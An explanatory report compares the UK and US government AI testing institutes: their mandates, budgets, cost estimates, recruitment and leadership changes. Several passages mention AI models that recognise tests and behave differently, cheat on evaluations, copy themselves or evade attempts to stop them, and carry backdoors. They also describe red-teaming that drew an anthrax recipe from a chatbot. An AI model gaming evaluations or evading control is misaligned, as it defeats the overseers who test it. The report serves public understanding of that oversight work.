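# Staffing, Budgets and Model Access of the UK and US Government AI Testing Institutes

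## What the two institutes are and what they are asked to judge

Britain and the United States each run a small government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, often before public release. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. CAISI is the most convenient short name for all three periods. Scientists and engineers at both bodies test models and report their findings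 to officials and to the companies that built them. Neither body can stop a release or order a company to hand over a model.

The institutes mainly evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Models stop counting as frontier models as newer ones appear, and there is no agreed threshold for what counts. The US government has recently tried to set one. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, is to classify new models using a secret benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. Developers who join the scheme may ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to count.

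An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Testers may measure what the model can do (such as finding a flaw in software), how it behaves when it works alone, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures developers take to keep a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Ability and safeguards need separate tests because a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still contain the knowledge, and a persistent user may get it out. Testers therefore want to measure the model's ability with the refusals disabled, and then try to get past the refusals. Outside testers have pre-deployment access when a company lets them do any of this before it releases the model.

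### The British institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in spring 2023. The government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June and was calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. In November, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. In the founding paper, the government gave the institute the aim of minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its staff were to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. The evaluations would cover abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the security of the systems, and the chance that people might lose control of them.

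Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with free speech or decide what counts as bias. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

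The AI Security Institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. Its website says its purpose is to understand the risks of advanced AI and the solutions to them, so that governments can keep the public safe. Its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend), control (how to oversee a model that does not), autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment, control and autonomy all grew out of the 2023 worry about losing control of AI, which was the most speculative item on the founding list and might have been the easiest to drop. The autonomy research includes whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to stop it. The institute also still studies effects on society, through work on how AI might sway people's views. It has dropped fairness, and none of its listed areas concerns bias or discrimination.

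Besides testing AI models, AISI researches better safeguards and pays outside researchers to do the same. It also publishes some of its testing software for anyone to use, including a tool called Inspect.

### The American centre

The US institute dates from the same week as the British one. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute within NIST at the Bletchley summit. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*, which relays a report from the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, describes the institute's job under Biden as defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on how to reduce them. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI companies willing to submit models for testing, and told it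 to check whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or could carry out malicious acts on their own.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The institute survived, though it did not take part in the AI summit in Paris that February. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials had settled on that name and on largely the same responsibilities. Days later Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025).

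The centre's testing mandate changed little. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group had lobbied for such work and had reason to welcome its survival, but he was right about testing. The June 2025 mission, reproduced in part by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, again made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" for tests and relied on voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons stayed on the list of risks to examine.

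The purposes around the testing did change. Lutnick asked CAISI to compare American models with those of adversaries, and to check the adversaries' models for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model). He also asked it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to secure US dominance of international AI standards, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The list of named risks no longer included malicious acts by a model on its own, and the risks now had to be "demonstrable". But NIST returned to the subject in October 2026, when it and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) during training and testing, as gHale (2026) reported in *Incident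 Response Practices for SI Agents*.

The "SI" in that title comes from the White House. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers, who chose "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that SI covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI. Trump's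 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

NIST last revised its general AI page, now headed *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the signing. The centre's name changed within about three weeks. NIST credited the renamed centre in its notice of the incident guidance, which gHale reported on 19 October. By 24 November, NIST was using "CAISSI" without explanation in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

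This last change left the mandate almost unchanged. The mission that NIST publishes under the heading *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now has "SI" where it had "AI" in 2025, and "NIST staff" where it mentioned the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. It still uses the name Department of Defense, although Trump's June 2026 order refers to a Secretary of War, so NIST seems to have changed little else.

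The new vocabulary can still mislead. Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The statutory definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes film recommenders. A CAISI paper on "SI" is therefore about AI as it exists now.

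### Advisers without powers

Neither AISI nor CAISI can keep a model off the market, whereas a medicines regulator can block a drug until it has seen the trial data. They issue no licences, and a company that declines to share a model with them breaks no law. The British government said when it founded its institute that it was not a regulator. Lutnick told an awards ceremony a week before he renamed the American institute that "we're not going to regulate it". In September 2026 the vice president, JD Vance, praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

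Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The German news site heise online describes the companies as "voluntold". The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns its section on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CAISI, whose mission covers unclassified evaluations, is thus one of several American bodies with a claim to judge these systems. Whether any of them should have legal powers is disputed.

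Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters and test them without the developer's consent. CAISI has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies, this way, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model.

### What judging a model requires

At the same ceremony Lutnick described the questions a public testing body ought to answer: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" The second question is much harder. To get from the first to the second, a state has to get access to the model, measure it, interpret the measurement and act on it, and it can do well at one step and fail at the next.

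A tester who gets the finished product, with its refusals intact, two days before launch learns little more than an early customer would. A fuller evaluation would require a version with reduced safeguards, enough time, and some knowledge of how the company trained the model. To use this access, an institute also needs staff who know what to look for and money for computing.

Measurement begins with the choice of a quantity. One that both institutes care about is uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. A high score on a biology exam does not settle whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory. To find out, testers can give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and subtract:

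uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

If 14 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the uplift is 35% minus 20%, or 15 percentage points. With groups that small, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the result is compatible with a large effect and with none. The result also depends on who the participants were, how long they had, and whether the group without the model could use a search engine. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST's draft on them is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

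Testers must interpret a score to judge what a model could do in the real world. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to draw out its best performance (a process called elicitation), or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. A high score can also mislead, because a model may cheat, and CAISI's researchers have written about agents that do. Even when a model doesn't cheat, the task is artificial. Breaking into a practice network shows some skill, but a real target has defenders, and the testers must judge how much difference they would make.

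The institutes mostly leave it to others to act on their findings. AISI's stated role is to inform governments so that they can protect the public, which leaves action to ministers, security services and the companies themselves. A developer might strengthen its safeguards or postpone a release. A government might warn hospitals and banks to repair their software, or refuse to buy the product. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. Timing limits all of these options. A company that receives a worrying result a week before launch can still change the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and the only option left is to prepare for their use.

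## What each institute costs to run

In 2026 the UK's AISI had about £66 million a year ($88 million), while the US's CAISI had about $15 million. A third of CAISI's money came from a loan that covered only two years. Published figures for AISI's funding include £66 million, £240 million and £360 million.

### CAISI's appropriation and its loan

For fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave CAISI $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). CAISI also had a $10 million loan to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts half of the loan towards 2026 in its May 2026 costing of CAISI's work, for a total of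 about $15 million.

By that count, CAISI had $10 million in fiscal 2024 and $15 million in each of the next two years, a total of $40 million. AISI gets $40 million every five and a half months. The loan also had a narrower purpose than CAISI's current mission. The fund granted it before Lutnick renamed the centre, to pay for building evaluation tools, testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely.

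Congress gave NIST $55 million in fiscal 2026 for all its AI research and measurement. Of that, $10 million was for CAISI, according to an April letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations. The full $55 million is often mistaken for CAISI's budget, which overstates its appropriation more than fivefold and makes the gap with Britain look modest.

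For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, breaks the request down. NIST wants $16.053 million to expand CAISI, of which about $11 million is for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. A further $0.947 million adjusts NIST's existing AI budget. Add both sums to the current $10 million and the total is exactly $27 million, so the adjustment seems to belong to CAISI as well. (The Institute for Progress describes the same request as "an $11 million base" plus $16 million. Its $11 million is the money CAISI already has, and the committee's is new.)

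The administration wants this increase while it shrinks the rest of NIST. It requested $853.9 million for the agency, down from $1,847.1 million the year before. Two-thirds of that drop comes from one-off projects that Congress had added to the 2026 budget, but the request would also cut $28 million from quantum research and $19 million from biotechnology. NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, with almost all of the increase going to CAISI.

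Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. The bill that would fund NIST was still a draft, dated 12 November, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had prepared for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the president's request, but gives no separate figure for CAISI. The higher total for NIST does not guarantee CAISI any money. Because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, a repeat of the usual $10 million would leave CAISI with a third less than it had last year.

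### AISI's three totals

On its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million per financial year (April to March) and mentions long-term commitments. The main one comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury's multi-year budget for departments. It gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so AISI's share averages £60 million a year.

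The average of £60 million a year assumes that the £240 million covers four years, but it may cover only three. In a February 2026 budget memorandum, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) explained that the review had fixed capital budgets up to 2029-30, but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29. Research counts as capital, and most of AISI's work is research, so the £240 million probably covers four years. Over three years, the average would be £80 million. The £66 million on the website lies between the two.

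The third total comes from a New York Times article of May 2026, republished by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It describes AISI as "backed by £360mil of government money" and compares this with about $10 million for CAISI "this year". At the current rate, £360 million is about five and a half years of funding, so reading both figures as annual would wrongly make AISI's budget 48 times CAISI's. The article does not specify which years the £360 million covers. It could be everything committed between 2023 and 2030, though that is a guess. The £66 million for 2025-26 and the £240 million for the following four years add up to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the institute's first two years.

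In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This cannot explain the £360 million in the Times, which was printed five months earlier, although adding it to the £240 million gives the same total. The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, but it gave a smaller item in the same package, research on AI and jobs, as £10 million per year. If AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise by £40 million a year, to roughly £100 million.

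Some of the money announced that day is for work close to AISI's but is not part of its budget. It includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

AISI's actual spending is hard to check. In the February memorandum, DSIT put its AI spending under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", together with broadband and two regulators, with no separate line for AISI. That heading held £108.4 million of day-to-day funding and £238.3 million of capital in 2025-26. AISI has since left DSIT, whose work Andy Burnham's government divided among other departments in July 2026. Computer Weekly reported that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the government's page for the institute places it in the Cabinet Office, so its spending will now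 appear in another set of accounts.

### The two budgets side by side

The fairest comparison uses one year's money for each institute. The table converts pounds at $1.33, the rate the Times used in May 2026. The rate had barely moved by October, when Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million to $161 million.

| Basis | CAISI | AISI | AISI's multiple |
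|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation alone, fiscal 2026 | $10m | £66m ($88m) | 8.8 |
| Appropriation and half the loan, fiscal 2026 | $15m | £66m ($88m) | 5.9 |
| The same, with AISI at its Spending Review average | $15m | £60m ($80m) | 5.3 |
| If Congress grants the fiscal 2027 request | $27m | £66m ($88m) | 3.3 |

The second row gives the best single comparison, and it agrees with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026. The two financial years start six months apart, but this hardly affects the result because AISI's figure is the same for each year. The last row leaves out the October money, and including it would widen the gap again.

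The table probably understates AISI's advantage in computing. Its website lists, separately from the £66 million, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public supercomputing, which AISI shares with other researchers. The website also lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, but it is unclear whether these come out of the annual budget. CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST and on agencies with expertise in weapons, whose costs appear elsewhere in the federal budget.

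### What the work ought to cost

AISI's budget is what Britain chose to spend, which may be more or less than the work requires. The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI needs. It took the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Lutnick's announcement assign to CAISI, estimated how many people each would take, and calculated what those people would cost.

The calculation starts from a salary of $195,200, which was the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale, in Washington in 2025. Multiplying by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running an agency gives about $350,000 per person. The model then adds 10% for other overheads. On that larger base it adds another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

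cost per person = $350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ $454,000

The think tank estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year and a full one $84 million. Dividing each budget by $454,000 gives a rough idea of how many people it could support. The headcounts and shares in this table come from that division, not from the think tank.

| Annual budget | People | Staff costs | Other overheads | Contracts and grants | Computing |
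|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15m (CAISI in fiscal 2026) | 33 | $11.6m | $1.2m | $1.3m | $1.0m |
| $26m (limited centre) | 57 | $20.0m | $2.0m | $2.2m | $1.8m |
| $84m (full centre) | 185 | $64.7m | $6.5m | $7.1m | $5.7m |

According to the think tank, a 57-person CAISI could run its core tests, such as those on weapons and cyber-attacks, on new American and foreign models, and write basic standards. It could do little to guide what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI or to help companies protect their technology from theft. The full centre would test more models more often and do the remaining jobs as well. The administration's $27 million request would therefore fund only the limited version. NIST prepared the request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in cyber-attack ability.

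The government's fiscal 2027 request would fund 34 new AI posts with a $16.053 million increase, or about $472,000 each, which is within 4% of the model's cost per person. The model is weaker on how many people the work needs and what they would use.

The Institute for Progress's cost model uses the same salary for all staff. The institute acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to pay above the GS-15 cap. These errors may roughly cancel in a centre with an ordinary mix of staff, but not in one that hired mostly senior specialists, as testing frontier models may require. The model may also count some overheads twice. Its multiplier of 1.8 comes from the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, so it should already include many of the overheads for which the model adds another 10%.

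The share for computing looks low. At 8% of the base it is under 7% of the total, or $5.7 million a year for a full centre. Yet elicitation sounds expensive from the think tank's own description, in which testers must try many set-ups of tools around a model to find the one that works best. AISI's red team, which tries to break through models' safeguards, sends thousands of automated prompts to a single system. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will do different work, and companies may let testers use their models free, but the figure is a rough guide to how much computing a government laboratory might use.

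AISI's staff numbers are another reason to doubt the split. At the model's rates, its $88 million would support about 194 people. DSIT (2026) counted just over 100 technical staff in its 2025-26 accounts, and the Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100. The total may well be higher than the Times figure, because AISI also has policy and operations staff. But unless it is close to 194, AISI spends more on things other than its own staff than the model assumes.

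The $84 million total is about $5 million more than the published rules produce. The four areas of work in the appendix add up to $52 million. The think tank allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which adds at most about $9 million. Overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to about $79 million. The accompanying spreadsheet may explain the difference.

A more important assumption is that evaluations, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates. The Institute for Progress expects this to let CAISI hire engineers early and later move them to other work. That seems optimistic, because by May 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a skilled person 20 hours. Once models can finish a test, it gives little information about how much further they could go, and somebody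 has to build a harder one.

The Institute for Progress's comparisons with other spending should carry little weight. The think tank compares the $84 million to the price of one F-35A fighter, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending. But the cost of testing a model does not depend on the size of the country, and the two institutes test many of the same models. The think tank also signed the April letter asking Congress for more money, so it is advocating for funding as well as analyzing it.

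### Proposals for more money

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation sets out what the agency is for and how much Congress may give it, and an appropriation provides the money. The CAISI bill that has made the most progress is an authorisation. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, and FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. That is double CAISI's usual appropriation but $7 million less than the administration had already requested.

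Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more, and said in July that the right amount would eventually be "closer to $100 million a year". He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had put $100 million for CAISI in a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. They have not introduced it because it lost most of its Democratic support over a clause overriding state AI laws. At the think tank's rates, $100 million would pay for about 220 people and $20 million for 44.

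FedScoop and Transformer gave different explanations for why the committee stopped at $20 million. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, attributed the limit to a House rule that caps how much new bills may allocate. The Appropriations Committee sets the cap, currently $20 million, and the rule reportedly stopped larger amendments before members could formally introduce them. Both explanations may be true, since a member can raise an amendment to make a point and then drop it. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase, so Democratic opposition was not the obstacle.

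The administration could also fund CAISI without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests moving money within NIST's main research account, about 70% of which it considers flexible, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. Moving money within the research account is the largest option, but the administration proposes to cut that account to $729 million. Excluding one-off projects, the cut is about $115 million, and any money moved to CAISI would come from laboratories that are already losing funding.

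One argument against simply adding funds is that hiring is difficult. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte at the July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", but also that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. Federal pay rules limit how far a larger budget can raise salaries, and if the budget grew from $15 million to $100 million in one year, it would probably grow faster than CAISI could hire. That is a reason to raise the budget in stages, but a weak reason to keep it at $10 million, which has to cover computing and contracts as well as salaries.

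Transformer argued in July that even a budget the size of AISI's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job, because no one in the federal government or the AI companies has to listen to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million the centre could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The fiscal 2027 request, for example, includes $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, but Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. If that decision stands, the money could pay for more evaluations, but the public would not see the results.

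## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

Both institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies, which pay far more. The Star reported in May 2026 that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. AISI staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), almost the same as the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, $195,200. Such similar limits do little to explain why AISI has more than 100 technical staff and CAISI probably has a few dozen people in total. AISI has several times CAISI's budget and has been a more stable employer.

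### How AISI hires and pays

British law requires departments to fill civil service posts on merit, after fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which independently oversees this rule, can approve exceptions that let a department hire without a full competition, and it has approved some for AISI. Exceptions are most useful for hiring specialists who already have an offer from a company and won't wait for a slow competition.

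Advertised posts take longer to fill. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for a Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems, which closed in August 2026, lists six hiring stages: a written application, a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. It also gives the full pay scale, with each salary made up of a base and a "technical allowance".

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
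|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total, so it nearly doubles some salaries. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the final increase, to £145,000, comes entirely from the allowance. AISI places this job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists because the work needs deep knowledge of frontier AI. The manager plans projects, tracks their progress and removes obstacles for the researchers, but the job is not itself a research post.

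AISI's pension contribution rate of 28.97% is high by the standards of private employers, but it applies only to base salary. At the top level, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with £42,000 if the rate applied to the full salary.

AISI still pays far less than the companies. A $2 million package is ten times its ceiling, and a larger allowance could not close that gap. AISI instead offers applicants things they cannot get elsewhere: access to several companies' models before release, plenty of computing, research without pressure to ship a product, and direct access to the prime minister's office. Staff can also publish some of their work, which matters to researchers because their reputations depend on publication. CAISI has been less able to offer this since the administration stopped it publishing its model assessments.

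Some AISI staff told The New York Times that they saw the job as a temporary "tour of duty", so AISI probably has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

Security vetting narrows the field further. The August post needs a clearance that normally requires applicants to have lived in Britain for five years. AISI considers people of any nationality, but the residence rule makes it harder to recruit from San Francisco, where much of the industry is based. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads AISI's red team, joined after studying at Harvard, so either the rule has exceptions or his post needs a lower clearance.

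### The mix of skills at AISI

By March 2026, three years after the government announced the original taskforce, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 100 technical staff. The institute says they come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and that its policy, operations and strategy teams include people from the prime minister's office, the security services and start-ups.

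Machine-learning skill alone would not be enough. The cyber and autonomous systems team, for example, needs people who know how real break-ins work, because it builds simulated computer networks for models to attack, creates sets of hacking puzzles, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. Testing in biology and chemistry also takes specialists. The Times watched four AI experts bombard a chatbot with automated questions until it produced a recipe for anthrax, but it takes a biologist to tell whether the recipe would work.

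AISI's leaders have similarly mixed backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and has also advised the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI, like CAISI, has lacked a permanent director, but Ian Hogarth has chaired the institute and its predecessor since 2023, which gives it a continuity of leadership that CAISI lacks.

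### CAISI under federal rules

The Associated Press called CAISI "tiny" in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), a story carried by ABC News. At the rates in the Institute for Progress's cost model, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about 22 people, and the temporary loan raised that to about 33 in fiscal 2026. The centre may have somewhat more staff if its average salary is below the model's top-of-scale figure. NIST has requested 34 new AI posts for fiscal 2027, which would roughly double the centre's staff if most of them went there.

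US federal agencies can use special authorities to hire scarce specialists without the usual competition, or to pay a few people above the normal scale. They can also borrow people from universities and nonprofits. The lender typically keeps paying the person's salary and benefits, and the government reimburses it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Georgetown University paid Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser under Biden, this way. Companies, including AI companies, cannot lend staff under this arrangement.

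A third route is to appoint a "special government employee", who may serve for up to 130 days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, worked on these terms and spread his days out. This arrangement suits an adviser better than a tester, since a company may hand over a model at short notice and the evaluation can't wait for the tester's next working day.

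### The layoffs that missed

Federal jobs are supposed to offer security in return for lower pay, but CAISI's jobs were not secure in early 2025. On the first day of Trump's second term, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are much easier to fire than other civil servants. This group covers new recruits, people who have moved between agencies and some who have just become managers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

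On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting those on probation. Most of CAISI's staff were on probation because the institute was barely a year old. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe, head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose its means of spotting when AI was likely to add to nuclear and biological risks.

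The prediction was wrong. Two weeks later, Axios reported in *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) that the office had "so far been spared". It gave three reasons: objections from members of Congress, general support for the office in the technology industry, and the technical expertise of its staff. Industry support helped to save the office, but it also raises doubts about the office's independence, because its job is to test the industry's products.

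Elon Musk led the cost-cutting drive that threatened the office while his company, xAI, signed an agreement to work with it. Axios raised the conflict of interest, but nothing in the outcome suggests that he used the threat to benefit xAI.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was among those who stayed. The Commerce Department had named him head of AI safety in 2024 as part of the institute's leadership team, whose members Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called "the best in their fields". His staying mattered because someone who knows how to test a frontier model may take months to find, much longer than it can take to replace a director. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had since "experienced departures", but did not say how many or from which teams.

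### Four heads in under two years

The layoffs left most of the team in place, but its leadership kept changing. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, two weeks before the reports of mass firings. She wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of that year, so neither the institute nor its parent had a permanent head when those reports came. In March 2026 Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, introduced its work to NIST's advisory committee, according to slides from NIST (2026).

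In April 2026, the administration then chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) broke the news on 23 April. Accounts differ on whether he ever held the post. Mitchell wrote that he was still "in the onboarding process" when the Commerce Department picked someone else, and corrected an earlier version of the story that said he was leaving CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes him as the previous director, pushed out after four days. Both accounts could be true if he had started work before completing the onboarding paperwork.

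The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration, having refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, so the department could have found the connection before making the offer.

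His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such history. Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research, and before that had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was a senior science administrator with experience of defence research and the White House. He resigned after three months, as The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) first reported on 20 July.

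A Commerce official told reporters that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary", according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department had not said this in April, when a spokesman announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. It may have planned a short term without saying so, or it may have come up with the explanation later. In October Fall became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

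Arvind Raman has been acting director of CAISI since Fall left. He was an engineering dean at Purdue University until he became director of NIST on 30 June 2026, and he took on CAISI as a second job three weeks later. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

Raman may not be the person who decides what the centre does. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report from the news site The Information, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about six months earlier to manage CAISI jointly with him. That was around the time of Burns's removal. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to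 Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

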